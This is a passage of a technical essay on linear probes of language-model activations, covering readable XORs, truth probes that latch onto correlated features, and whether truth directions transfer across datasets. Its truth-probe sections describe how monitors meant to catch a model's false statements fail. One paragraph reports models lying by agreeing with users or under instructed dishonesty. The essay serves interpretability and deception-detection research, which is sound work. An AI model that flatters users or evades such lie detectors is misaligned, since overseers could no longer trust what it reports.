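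Other attempts were less successful. One commenter combined the names with the sentiment of Amazon reviews in a different model. Probes reached over 90% on each feature but no more than 75% on their XOR, the accuracy that predicting "a or b" would give. The commenter reported low confidence in this result. Another commenter reported that in Pythia 70M, a very small model, XOR accuracy exceeded 75% only at the last layer of one training checkpoint.

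### Does the model compute XORs because it needs them?

Some XORs are clearly useful. When a question is followed by "yes" or "no", the answer is correct if the word matches the fact, and matching is the complement of XOR. Negation is similar. In Marks's data, "not" XOR "true statement" indicates whether the claim would be true without the word "not", so "Chicago is not in Madagascar" and "Chicago is in the United States" get opposite labels. Marks's success with this XOR is therefore not very surprising.

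"Alice" XOR "not" is harder to explain this way. The model would have to compute many XORs before determining which ones a text required. A commenter on the post argued that this may be sensible for a transformer, since early layers have little information about the task and later layers can select whatever proves useful. He predicted that unused XORs would become rarer if developers trained a model to be sparse or distilled it into a smaller one.

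A model can't do this for every combination of its features. Ten features have 45 pairs but 1,013 XORs of two or more features, and each added feature roughly doubles the number of XORs. Another commenter used a theorem by Forster to show that making every XOR of n independent features linearly readable takes at least about 2^(n/2) dimensions. For 25 features, that is about 5,800 dimensions, more than Llama 2 13B has. A model that routinely computes XORs must therefore leave some out, and the explanation must account for this limit.

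Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give further reason to doubt that all combinations are linearly readable. They study polynomial probes, the simplest of which are linear. A degree 2 probe can also multiply parts of an activation, so it can compute the product ab itself. On a task about agreement between tokens in Pythia models, a restricted degree 2 probe beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points of AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. If the models had already represented the necessary combinations linearly, multiplication should have added little.

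### How XOR can appear as a by-product

Alternatively, XORs may become readable because of computations the model performs for other reasons. Marks first tested whether any large network would make XORs readable by chance. He shuffled the weights within each of Llama's weight matrices and repeated the experiment. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not", because each word still had a fixed vector, but the probe for their XOR no longer exceeded 75% accuracy.

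This control shows that size alone isn't enough, at least after so many scrambled layers. It doesn't show that the trained model learned to compute XORs because they were useful, since the necessary interactions could be a side effect of learning something else. Random weights can also be enough under some conditions. Fabien Roger passed artificial features through ten small random networks in sequence, each of which added its output to its input. XORs were readable when each feature appeared many times in the input, but not when it appeared only once. Features in transformers are often redundant in this way, though perhaps not to the same degree.

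Marks leaned towards an explanation based on noisy, correlated features. A model might have a feature for "Michael Jordan" that is active only when the first name is Michael and the last name is Jordan. This feature supplies the product ab, which lets a linear probe compute the XOR of the two names. A model is unlikely to have such a feature for "Alice" and "not", but many useful features might each be slightly more or less active when both are present than their separate effects would predict. A probe could add up these weak signals. Marks was not satisfied with this account, because a nearly perfect probe would need either many such features or a few with very little noise.

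Another proposal in the comments needs no special features. Attention heads have a limited amount of attention to divide among tokens, so a head that helps copy both a and b may copy less of a when b is present. The representation of a then changes systematically with b, which is enough to produce the tetrahedron. This explanation predicts a small separation between the XOR classes, which fits Marks's principal component plots. "Not" appeared in the first component and "Alice" in the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth.

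In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) gives an example where the network's training task is known. The network took 100 true-or-false inputs, three of them true at a time, and passed them through one layer of 1,000 neurons. Each neuron output its weighted sum of the inputs, or zero if that sum was negative. A linear readout then had to report "a and b" for all 4,950 pairs of inputs.

Training gave each input one of two weights at each neuron, in no visible pattern. The weights were typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the connections and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair of inputs a and b, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, one for each combination of weights. The table leaves out the other inputs and includes a constant of 0.05 in every sum. In the column headings, + stands for a weight of 0.1 and − for a weight of −0.25. The first sign is for a and the second is for b.

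| | + + | + − | − + | − − |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of neurons | 56% | 19% | 19% | 6% |
| Output, neither true | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Output, only a true | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Output, only b true | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Output, both true | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readout weights for a | 4 | 2.67 | −4 | −2.67 |
| Readout weights for XOR | 0 | 6.67 | 6.67 | −13.33 |

(The paper's formula for a swaps the two middle groups, so it gives b instead. The table corrects this.) The four groups' responses differ enough that any function of a and b can be written as a weighted sum of them. A probe can therefore read XOR from these neurons even though the network learned to compute AND. Newgas found a similar pattern after fixing the first layer at random values and training only the readout. In both cases, the other inputs add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over many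 neurons.

### Training a probe where b is always false

Readable XORs could cause a problem even for probes trained for other labels. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for a on data where b is always false. In that data, a and a XOR b are the same label, so the probe could fit the data by reading either one. When b is true, the two labels are opposites, so a probe that reads a XOR b will be wrong every time.

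In practice, the probe will usually read a mixture of the two. Suppose a, b and a XOR b each have their own perpendicular axis. True and false are +1 and −1 on the axes for a and b, and +s and −s on the XOR axis. Where b is false, the two training clusters are at (1, −1, s) and (−1, −1, −s). The line between them points in the direction (1, 0, s). A probe that uses this direction gives the scores below to examples where a is true, and the same scores with the opposite sign to examples where a is false.

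| Size of the XOR axis, s | Score where b is false (1 + s²) | Score where b is true (1 − s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | −3 |

Marks's original argument corresponds to s = 1, where the probe can't detect a at all when b is true, so its accuracy falls to 50%. Since b could be any feature that happens to be constant in the training data, he reasoned that linear probes should almost never work on new kinds of text. b causes this failure even though it doesn't vary with the label in training, as an ordinary correlated feature would.

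Probes often do work on new kinds of text, though. Shah replied that basic features such as *a* are more salient than XORs, meaning that activations vary more along their directions. The table supports this. The effect of the XOR axis depends on the square of its length, so if it is half as long as the *a* axis, every example stays on the correct side. The margin is smaller than it was in training, so noise will cause more errors.

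Marks's own transfer tests gave mixed results. A truth probe trained on "Alice" statements worked well on "Bob" statements, but one trained on statements without "not" transferred much less well to negated ones. This difference makes sense if useful XORs are more salient than accidental ones. Without "not", a statement is true exactly when its underlying claim is true, so a probe can learn to track whether the claim is true. It will then be wrong about negated statements.

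### Why regularisation favours the basic feature

Regularisation, a penalty on large weights that researchers commonly use when training probes, has a similar effect. If the XOR axis is short, a probe needs a large weight to get the same output from it. Newgas notes that this also happens in the toy model. The squares of the four readout weights in the table add up to about 46 for a and 267 for XOR. The gap is even wider when each group's weight is divided among its neurons, because XOR relies most on the smallest group. A penalised probe should therefore favour a. If the penalty is on the weights' absolute sizes instead of their squares, the probe can favour XOR instead for some settings of the network.

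A probe that leans towards a can still be affected by b. Suppose a probe for a is trained on the toy model's outputs with b always false. The smallest weights that separate "only a" from "neither" are proportional to the difference between those two rows, which gives 2, 2, −1 and −1 for individual neurons in the four groups. In convenient units, the weighted sum of the outputs is 1.0 for "neither" and 3.6 for "only a", so the threshold halfway between them is 2.3. The sum for "both" is 4.5, well above the threshold, but the sum for "only b" is 2.25, so a little noise would make the probe wrongly classify a as true in nearly half of those cases.

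Training also tends to make simple features more salient. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two labels from 32 binary inputs. The easy label was the value of one input. The hard label was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1, which extends XOR from two inputs to four. The networks predicted both labels perfectly on held-out data, but the easy label explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer and completely determined the two clusters visible in the first two principal components.

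This is partly because networks learn easy features first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard label first, the gap narrowed but did not close. Networks can also represent hard features in more ways. For example, a network can compute XOR as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", which produce different activation patterns. *Representation biases* (2025) warns that principal component analysis can therefore bias researchers towards only some of the features a network uses.

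This makes it harder to identify by-products by their salience. XOR was faint in Marks's plots, as we would expect if the model had no use for it. But the hard label was also faint in these networks, which had to compute it to do their task. Low variance makes a feature less likely to dominate a probe, but it doesn't show that the feature is accidental.

### Seven labels from two features

When two binary features, a and b, produce four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, the clusters can be split into two nonempty groups in seven ways, and a linear probe can separate the groups perfectly in every case. The seven splits are a, b, a XOR b, and the four that separate one corner from the rest, such as "a and not b". A researcher who treated every successful probe as evidence of a concept would credit the model with seven concepts, when it may have only two features and a slight interaction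 between them.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used interventions to test how much of what a true-or-false probe reads in Gemma 2 9B Instruct also affects the model's behaviour. The study broke the probe's direction down into sparse autoencoder features and ranked them once by their alignment with the probe and once by their effect on the model's behaviour. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked highly on both changed up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only for alignment and 1% for random features.

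An equivalent test for "Alice" XOR "not" would remove the interaction while leaving the separate effects of "Alice" and "not" in place, then check whether any of the model's predictions changed. Marks's experiments didn't include such a test. They show that the model's activations differ across all four combinations in a way that lets a hyperplane separate the cases where the XOR is true from those where it is false, but they give no reason to think the XOR is one of the model's concepts.

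## Truth and correctness: probes that read a correlated feature

Researchers train truth probes to tell from a language model's activations whether a statement is true or an answer is correct, and hope to use them to catch a model's false statements. But true and false statements usually differ in other ways too. For example, true ones tend to be more probable as text. A probe that reads one of these differences can score as well as one that reads truth, as long as that difference is correlated with truth.

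### Reading the wrong feature with 95% accuracy

Suppose each activation is

h = a·e₁ + 3b·e₂ + noise,

where e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1. The feature a is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The feature b is also 1 or −1, and could represent whether a statement combines words that often occur together. The noise in each direction is normal with a standard deviation of 1. In the training data, half the statements are true, and b equals a in 95% of them.

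A probe that reads only a is wrong when noise pushes the first coordinate past zero, which is 1 unit away, so its accuracy is 84%. The value of b is 3 units from zero, and noise pushes it past zero in only about 0.1% of cases. A probe that reads only b is therefore right almost exactly when b matches a, so its accuracy is about 95%. On new data where b is unrelated to a, its accuracy falls to 50%.

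Held-out statements from the same collection can't reveal this problem, because b matches a in 95% of them too. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies a case where the match is exact, because the truth and the answer prescribed to the model determine each other in the training contexts. Validation on the same kind of context can't show which one a probe has learned. When the fitting data also included contexts where the two disagreed, a probe recovered the truth with an AUROC of 1.000 in the final layer.

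### Probe weights and the difference between class means

A researcher can get a truth direction from this data using the difference between the class means or a probe's weight vector. Among true statements, b averages 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so their mean activation is (1, 2.7). The mean for false statements is (−1, −2.7), so the difference between the means is (2, 5.4).

Linear discriminant analysis turns this difference into probe weights:

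w = Σ⁻¹(μ_true − μ_false).

Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how activations with the same label vary. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on directions along which they vary a lot. In this example, the variance is 1 along e₁ and 2.71 along e₂, because mismatches between a and b add 1.71. The weights are therefore (2, 5.4/2.71), or about (2, 2).

| Probe | Weights | b matches a in 95% of cases | b unrelated to a | b matches a in 5% of cases |
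|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only a | (1, 0) | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Reads only b | (0, 1) | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Mean difference | (2, 5.4) | 95% | 50% | 6% |
| Linear discriminant | (2, 2) | 95% | 54% | 13% |

Neither method recovers e₁, the direction of a. The discriminant's weights are 45 degrees away from it, and the mean difference is 70 degrees away.

The mean difference is better at recovering the truth direction when the other feature is unrelated to truth. Marks and Tegmark (2023) use such a case to argue for the mean difference in *The Geometry of Truth*. Suppose truth adds a·(1, 0) to the activation and an independent feature f, also 1 or −1, adds 3f·(1, 1). The effects of f cancel in the class means, so the mean difference is (2, 0), exactly along the truth direction. But a probe with these weights is right only 51% of the time, because f affects the first coordinate three times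 as much as truth does. The discriminant's weights are proportional to (10, −9), which nearly cancels f and raises accuracy to 77%. These weights are 42 degrees away from the truth direction, for the same reason that the best probe for "cat" pointed away from the "cat" vector in the first section.

Which vector is closer to the concept therefore depends on how the other features relate to the label, which researchers usually don't know. Both vectors also come only from activations and labels, so they would be the same whether later layers use a, b or something else that correlates with both.

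Steering experiments confirm that the mean difference works well only sometimes. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat with mean-difference vectors on 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the two classes were better separated along the line between their means.

### Marks and Tegmark's test of a truth direction

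Earlier truth probes had failed on statements containing "not", which suggested that the probes were reading something other than truth. To investigate this, Marks and Tegmark built datasets of simple statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger. In other datasets, they negated these statements or joined them with "and" or "or".

The negated statements provide a test like those in the last column of the table. In LLaMA-2-70B, the truth of city statements correlated at 0.85 with the probability the model gave to their text, but for negated city statements the correlation was −0.63. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the statement false.

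Marks and Tegmark used activations from the end of each statement. In principal component plots for the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for "larger than" statements was opposite to the direction for "smaller than" statements. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two directions were the same.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares its probes with classifiers that use only the words of a statement. A word classifier trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements was wrong every time, presumably because a large first number tends to make "larger than" statements true and "smaller than" statements false. On the same test, the mean-difference probe was right only 7% of the time in the 13B model and 55% in the 70B model. Elsewhere, the paper finds that word classifiers do little better than chance on most of the datasets, and that the probes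 transfer substantially better than the word classifiers do.

Probes trained on both kinds of number comparison were over 95% accurate on Spanish translations in the two larger models, with each of three training methods. Shared topic or wording is an unlikely explanation for this transfer. Other probes, trained on nonfactual text that ended in either the most probable token or the 100th most probable, did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones. The models' activations therefore carry information about truth beyond how probable the text is.

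In the interventions, the model labelled Spanish translations TRUE or FALSE. Marks and Tegmark added a truth vector to the activations of false statements and measured the change in the answer. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones.

| Training data | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, mean difference | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, mean difference |
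|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Probable and improbable text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

The mean difference had the larger effect in every row, although the probes trained on factual statements classified the translations about equally well. Part of the gap may come from the lengths of the vectors. The team scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement gave it the same probe score as the average true one. The logistic regression vector is therefore the projection of the mean difference onto the probe's direction, so it is shorter than the mean difference unless the two directions coincide.

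In the last row, a vector from nonfactual text changed the answers almost as much as vectors from true and false statements, although its probe classified truth poorly overall. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish translations. The interventions show that the model's answers depend on these directions, but for this dataset they can't show that the directions represent truth rather than probability.

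### Negation in early and middle layers

Whether a truth probe works on negated statements also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on plain statements about cities at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The probes were nearly perfect on held-out plain statements from layer 4 onward. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so they ranked nearly every false negated statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both plain and negated statements.

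Bürger and colleagues had proposed that truth occupies two dimensions, a general one that separates true from false in every statement and one that reverses for negated statements. The second is an XOR of truth and negation, like the one Marks found. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. They explained equal shares at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, and the general direction explained more in later layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing.

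### Two class means in TruthfulQA

Within one dataset, a very simple geometry can be enough to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Their main dataset was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. They ran each model on a question followed by one of its answers and saved the last token's activation. Linear probes for correctness reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 on new questions.

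The team then restricted the probe to a few dimensions, chosen for how strongly they vary with the label. The probe worked best with between 2 and 8 dimensions in every model. In GPT-2, the AUROC was 0.72 with one dimension, 0.76 with three and 0.62 with 32. With a yes-or-no label, the first dimension this method finds is the mean difference, after rescaling each coordinate. A probe using only that dimension came within 0.07 of the best score in every model. The additional dimensions probably let the probe adjust for variation within each class, as the linear discriminant does. So the range of 2 to 8 is where a probe with limited data works best, and it doesn't measure how many separate things the model represents about correctness.

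Inside this subspace, a classifier that picked the nearer class mean matched the trained probe to within 0.02. It also needed few labels; in GPT-2, 25 examples gave 90% of its full-data AUROC. Performance fell by 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points when the team allowed two or three means per class, so they concluded that each class forms a single cluster.

The drop is good evidence that two means work better for TruthfulQA, but weaker evidence about the number of clusters. In the example with a and b, each class has two clusters, since b can be 1 or −1. Using one mean per class gives 95% accuracy. Using one for each of the four clusters lowers it to 84%, because the class of the nearest mean then depends only on the first coordinate and no longer on b. Extra means can therefore lower accuracy even when the extra clusters are real.

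Cho and colleagues steered Qwen2 7B along the probe's direction, which changed the error rate on held-out questions from 61% at one extreme to 52% at the other. Steering along random directions had little effect. This shows that the probe's direction affects the output, but not how many dimensions are involved. To estimate that number, they applied distributed alignment search, the method used to locate sums in calendar questions, to five models. Swapping one to five dimensions worked best.

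### Perpendicular directions and scores below chance

The TruthfulQA probes performed poorly on other datasets. Their average AUROC on three other question and fact-checking sets ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 across models. On HaluEval, a set of correct and hallucinated answers, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.47. Probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, and their direction was nearly perpendicular to the TruthfulQA direction (cosine 0.08).

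A cosine near zero is weak evidence by itself. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, point out that activations vary mostly along a small number of directions, while a probe's weights can differ along thousands of others without affecting its predictions. They therefore weight the cosine by the covariance Σ of the test data:

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂).

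The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. For example, probes with weights (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5) have an ordinary cosine of 0.04. If the three coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 100, 1 and 1, their weighted cosine is 0.80, because both scores depend mostly on the first coordinate. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine predicted how well probes transferred with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is not very surprising, because a probe whose scores agree with those of an accurate probe will usually be accurate too.

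For HaluEval, the low AUROC of 0.18 is more informative than the cosine. A probe that read a feature unrelated to the HaluEval labels would score about 0.5, so this probe read one that tends to go with correct answers in TruthfulQA and with hallucinated ones in HaluEval, like b in the last column of the first table. Cho and colleagues instead interpret the low score as a sign that the correctness direction points elsewhere. They ruled out answer length as an explanation for the TruthfulQA results, since a probe using only length scored 0.54.

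### What joint training finds

Cho and colleagues' remedy is to train one probe on several datasets. Such a probe can succeed because the datasets share a concept, or because it adds up a different cue for each. Suppose four datasets each encode truth along their own axis, as +4 or −4 with unit noise on every axis. The sum of the four separate probes has a signal of 4 and noise with a standard deviation of 2, so it is 98% accurate on all four datasets, but only 50% accurate on a fifth dataset with its own axis. Testing on a dataset left out of training can therefore help distinguish a shared concept from a collection of cues, since either can produce high accuracy on new examples from the training datasets.

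Cho and colleagues trained on three datasets at a time and tested on the remaining one. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three datasets other than TruthfulQA and HaluEval.

| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained jointly, test dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |

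In the larger models, the probes evidently detected something the datasets share, which could be correctness or a common cue, such as how plausible an answer sounds. GPT-2 gained nothing, although a probe trained on TruthfulQA could read correctness in it. We would expect this if the datasets had separate cues. The larger models in the study had instruction training and the smaller ones did not, so size may not be the cause of the difference.

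Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, got a more negative result with seven datasets. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions but mostly failed to transfer between these and the biology or mathematics sets. Probes trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh scored much lower than probes trained on the seventh. A new probe restricted to combinations of the other six probes' directions also scored lower.

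Azizian and colleagues trained a joint probe on all seven datasets, and it performed about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes. They take this as evidence that the directions are nearly perpendicular, since overlapping probes would interfere with each other. But if all seven probes pointed in the same direction, their sum would too, and it would also match the joint probe. The failure on left-out datasets is better evidence for separate cues.

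The two studies also measured different things. Cho and colleagues gave models answers written by people or other systems, while Azizian and colleagues used each model's own answers and predicted whether they were correct. A model that makes a mistake in a mathematics problem may have no information that its answer is wrong, but it can often recognise an error in someone else's answer. A model could therefore have a direction for the truth of supplied statements even if its own mistakes have no common direction.

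### How far a truth direction transfers

Some evidence favours a truth direction that is shared across subjects. Ying and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the others. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities, including negated ones. The sums and the city statements share almost no wording, so the probe is unlikely to be reading a common surface cue.

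*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) explains why training could produce such a direction. In the paper's data, true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones, so tracking truth helps a model predict what comes next. A one-layer transformer trained on such data first memorised individual facts, and only later learned to separate true from false linearly.

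The same direction can fail on closely related tasks. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on the two-city version had an AUROC of 0.57 on these statements, close to chance, while one trained on the five-city version reached 0.82. According to *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), Orgad and colleagues had also found that probes transfer between similar tasks but not between different ones.

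Sometimes the information itself becomes harder to read. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos to statements, negated them, reordered their words or translated them. They retrained the probes on each changed version, so a mismatch between the probes' training and test data could not explain a drop. True and false statements still became harder to separate as the text became less like the models' training data.

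Ying and colleagues found two kinds of lying that their factual probes largely missed. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the model was prompted to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements were labeled as lies because they went against the prompt. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on both kinds of lying and on ordinary facts. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one dataset fails to find it.

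But the second kind of lying reverses the labels, so a probe that read only factual truth could not classify both those statements and ordinary facts correctly. The joint probe must read something else, such as whether a statement fits the request, or combine different cues for the two contexts.

Their steering results also fit such a combination. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions and measured the log-odds of a correct answer against an incorrect one. Directions specific to one dataset raised the log-odds by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered them by 0.07. These effects are small, and the general direction also reflected agreement with users, which isn't relevant to factual questions. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the model's answers.

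## Choosing and checking a probe for categorical and cyclic concepts

Truth probes often scored well on new statements of a familiar kind but failed on unfamiliar kinds. Tests of a concept's shape also depend on what is held out. Training a probe on the other six days and testing it on Wednesday can show much more about where Wednesday lies relative to them than testing it on new sentences about Wednesday after it has trained on all seven. The right probe and the right data to hold out depend on whether the labels are unordered, have only two values or form a cycle.

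### Unordered categories

For classes such as languages or kinds of animal, a softmax probe tests whether a model's activations separate the classes. A simpler probe assigns each activation to the nearest class mean. It has no weights to train, and studying how the classes are arranged requires the same means. If the softmax probe does much better, the activations within each class probably vary more in some directions than in others, which only the trained weights can correct for.

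Noise can distort the distances between class means. Suppose each activation has 4,096 numbers, and each number varies within a class with a standard deviation of 1. Even if two classes have the same true mean, the squared distance between their averages over n sentences each is typically 2 × 4,096/n. With 100 sentences per class that is 82, so the averages lie about 9 units apart. This distance is about the same for every pair of classes, so noise alone can make the class averages look like the corners of a regular simplex.

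To correct for this, a researcher can split each class's sentences in half and compute the class mean separately in each half. This gives two independent estimates of the difference between any two class means. Their dot product equals the true squared distance between the means on average, because their errors are unrelated.

Noise also inflates the rank of the class means, which is the number of dimensions they span around their centre, so the means of seven classes almost always span six dimensions. To filter out this noise, a researcher can find the principal components of the means in one half of the data and keep those along which the means from the other half vary in the same way. The variance along each component matters as well as the number of components. In the word-count example for weekdays, all six dimensions were real, but the two that formed the circle held 62% of the variance.

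It also helps to compare a probe for one grouping with probes for other groupings of the same classes. For example, the seven days of the week can be split into a group of three and a group of four in 35 ways. If each day forms a tight cluster, a hyperplane can make 2 of these splits when the days lie on a line, 7 when they lie on a circle and all 35 when they form a simplex. If a probe for Monday, Wednesday and Friday does no better than probes for the other 34 splits, its score is no evidence that the model treats those days as a group.

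Bernardi, Benna and colleagues turned this comparison into a measure called shattering dimensionality in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2020). It is a linear decoder's accuracy averaged over every way of splitting the conditions into two equal groups. They applied it to recordings from monkeys doing a task with eight kinds of trial. These eight conditions also have 35 such splits.

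### Holding out a combination of conditions

The monkeys' task combined four images with two contexts, giving eight kinds of trial. The context determined which images required the monkey to release a button and which earned a reward, and it changed without warning after 50 to 70 trials. A decoder could identify the context by learning a separate, unrelated pattern of activity for each kind of trial. Testing on ordinary held-out trials wouldn't detect this, because they belong to the same eight kinds.

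Bernardi and colleagues therefore trained the decoder on some kinds of trial and tested it on others. For example, a decoder that learns to identify the context using only rewarded trials must identify it in unrewarded ones. They averaged the accuracy over all ways of choosing the training and test conditions, and called the result cross-condition generalisation performance. The table shows how it differs from ordinary decoding in a simplified case with four conditions: two contexts, each with and without a reward.

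| Arrangement of the four conditions | Splits that a linear decoder can read | Cross-condition generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Random positions | all | at chance |
| Two clusters, one per context | context only | high for context |
| Square | context and reward, but not their XOR | high for both |
| Square bent out of its plane | all | high for both |

The last row matters because high shattering dimensionality does not rule out shared axes. In all three brain areas the team recorded, several variables generalised across conditions, and a linear decoder could also read many other splits.

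The emotion example used the same kind of test, training a valence probe on joy and anger and testing it on calm and sadness. This test is also useful for XOR. In the earlier example, where XOR had its own axis of size s, a probe trained only on inputs where the second feature was false pointed along (1, 0, s).

When the second feature is true, the point where the features differ, (−1, 1, s), scores s² − 1, and the point where they match, (1, 1, −s), scores 1 − s². If s is less than 1, the probe gets both wrong. Probing for an XOR that is only a weak by-product can therefore give 100% accuracy on ordinary held-out data and 0% across conditions.

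A score below chance is informative in real data too. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* describes a classifier trained to tell whether a participant's own position was on the left or right of a screen. It scored 0.73 when tested on the position of the prey the participant had chosen, and 0.32 on the position of the prey not chosen. Both scores were far from those with shuffled labels. The low score means that the same axis separates left from right for the unchosen prey, but in the opposite direction.

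### Two-class labels

A linear probe for a yes-or-no label always reduces the activation to a single number, so its accuracy can't show whether the label has only one axis. Removing the difference between the class means from every activation and training a second linear probe on all the data can't show this either, because the second probe will fail whether or not more information about the label remains.

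This follows because the loss that logistic regression minimises is convex in the probe's score, so its average over a class is never lower than the loss at the class's average score. When the class means are equal, both classes have the same average score whatever the weights. No choice of weights can then give a lower training loss than giving every activation the same score.

In a simplified version of Bürger and colleagues' picture of truth, true plain statements are at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1), while true negated statements are at (1, −1) and false ones at (−1, 1). If all four kinds are equally common, the difference between the true and false class means is (2, 0). Removing that direction leaves only the second coordinate, which is 1 for true plain statements and false negated ones, and −1 for the rest. A linear probe trained on all four kinds is then at chance, but one trained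 only on plain statements still classifies those perfectly.

A better check is therefore to estimate the mean difference on one part of the data, remove it, and then train a separate probe within each known condition. If those probes also fail, one axis is probably enough for the conditions tested. When the conditions are unknown, researchers can train a small neural network to detect differences in spread or clustering that linear probes miss. Neither check shows whether the axis represents the intended concept or a correlated one, so researchers still need data in which the two disagree.

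### Angle, radius and period

For cycles, the circular probe predicts the cosine and sine of each position. Its R² depends on both the output's angle and its distance from the centre, which are better measured separately. If every output points exactly towards the right day but has a radius of 0.1, R² is only 0.19, although the angular error is zero.

The angular error is the shorter distance around the circle between the predicted and true angles, so it can't exceed 180°. Guessing weekdays at random gives an average error of 88°. The output's radius needs reporting as well, because a little noise can completely change the angle of an output close to the centre.

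Varying the period tests whether the fit depends on the cycle. The usual probe's target angle goes around once in seven days. A researcher can also fit targets that go around two or three times in seven days, with the angle 2πka/7 for day a and k = 2 or 3. The table gives the R² of each fit for tight clusters.

| Arrangement of the days | Once a week | Twice a week | Three times a week |
|---|---|---|---|
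| Line | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Circle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplex | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On a circle, only the usual targets work, because waves with different values of k are uncorrelated over seven evenly spaced days. On a simplex, all three sets of targets work equally well. When the clusters are tight, their three scores always add up to half the number of dimensions the class means span.

For a long sequence of values, other periods are worth testing too, as Feucht and colleagues did for sums.

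### Why seven clusters fit any circle

The simplex passes the usual test because its corners are affinely independent, meaning that the six differences x₁ − x₇, …, x₆ − x₇ are linearly independent. Let t₁, …, t₇ be any seven target points in the plane. A linear map can send independent vectors anywhere, so there is a matrix P with

P(xᵢ − x₇) = tᵢ − t₇ for i = 1, …, 6.

Choosing the constant c = t₇ − Px₇ then gives Pxᵢ + c = tᵢ for all seven days. The proof doesn't depend on how the targets are arranged, so it works equally well if they form a circle in calendar order, a circle in alphabetical order or the outline of a house.

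Restricting the probe to a few principal components makes this only slightly harder for weekdays, but much harder for months. Engels and colleagues used five components to avoid overfitting. After centring, a list of seven numbers has six degrees of freedom. If the five components all separate the days, a probe can match on average five sixths of the variance of a randomly ordered circle, for an R² of 0.83. For twelve months, five components cover only five of eleven degrees of freedom, and the average R² falls to 0.45.

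### Comparing 360 cyclic orders

A good fit to the calendar order means more if other orders fit worse. Seven days have 7! = 5,040 orders, but many describe the same cyclic order. Starting from a different day only rotates the targets, and listing the days backwards only reflects them. The probe can make the same rotation or reflection, so its error doesn't change. Each cyclic order appears 7 × 2 = 14 times, so there are 5,040/14 = 360 distinct ones.

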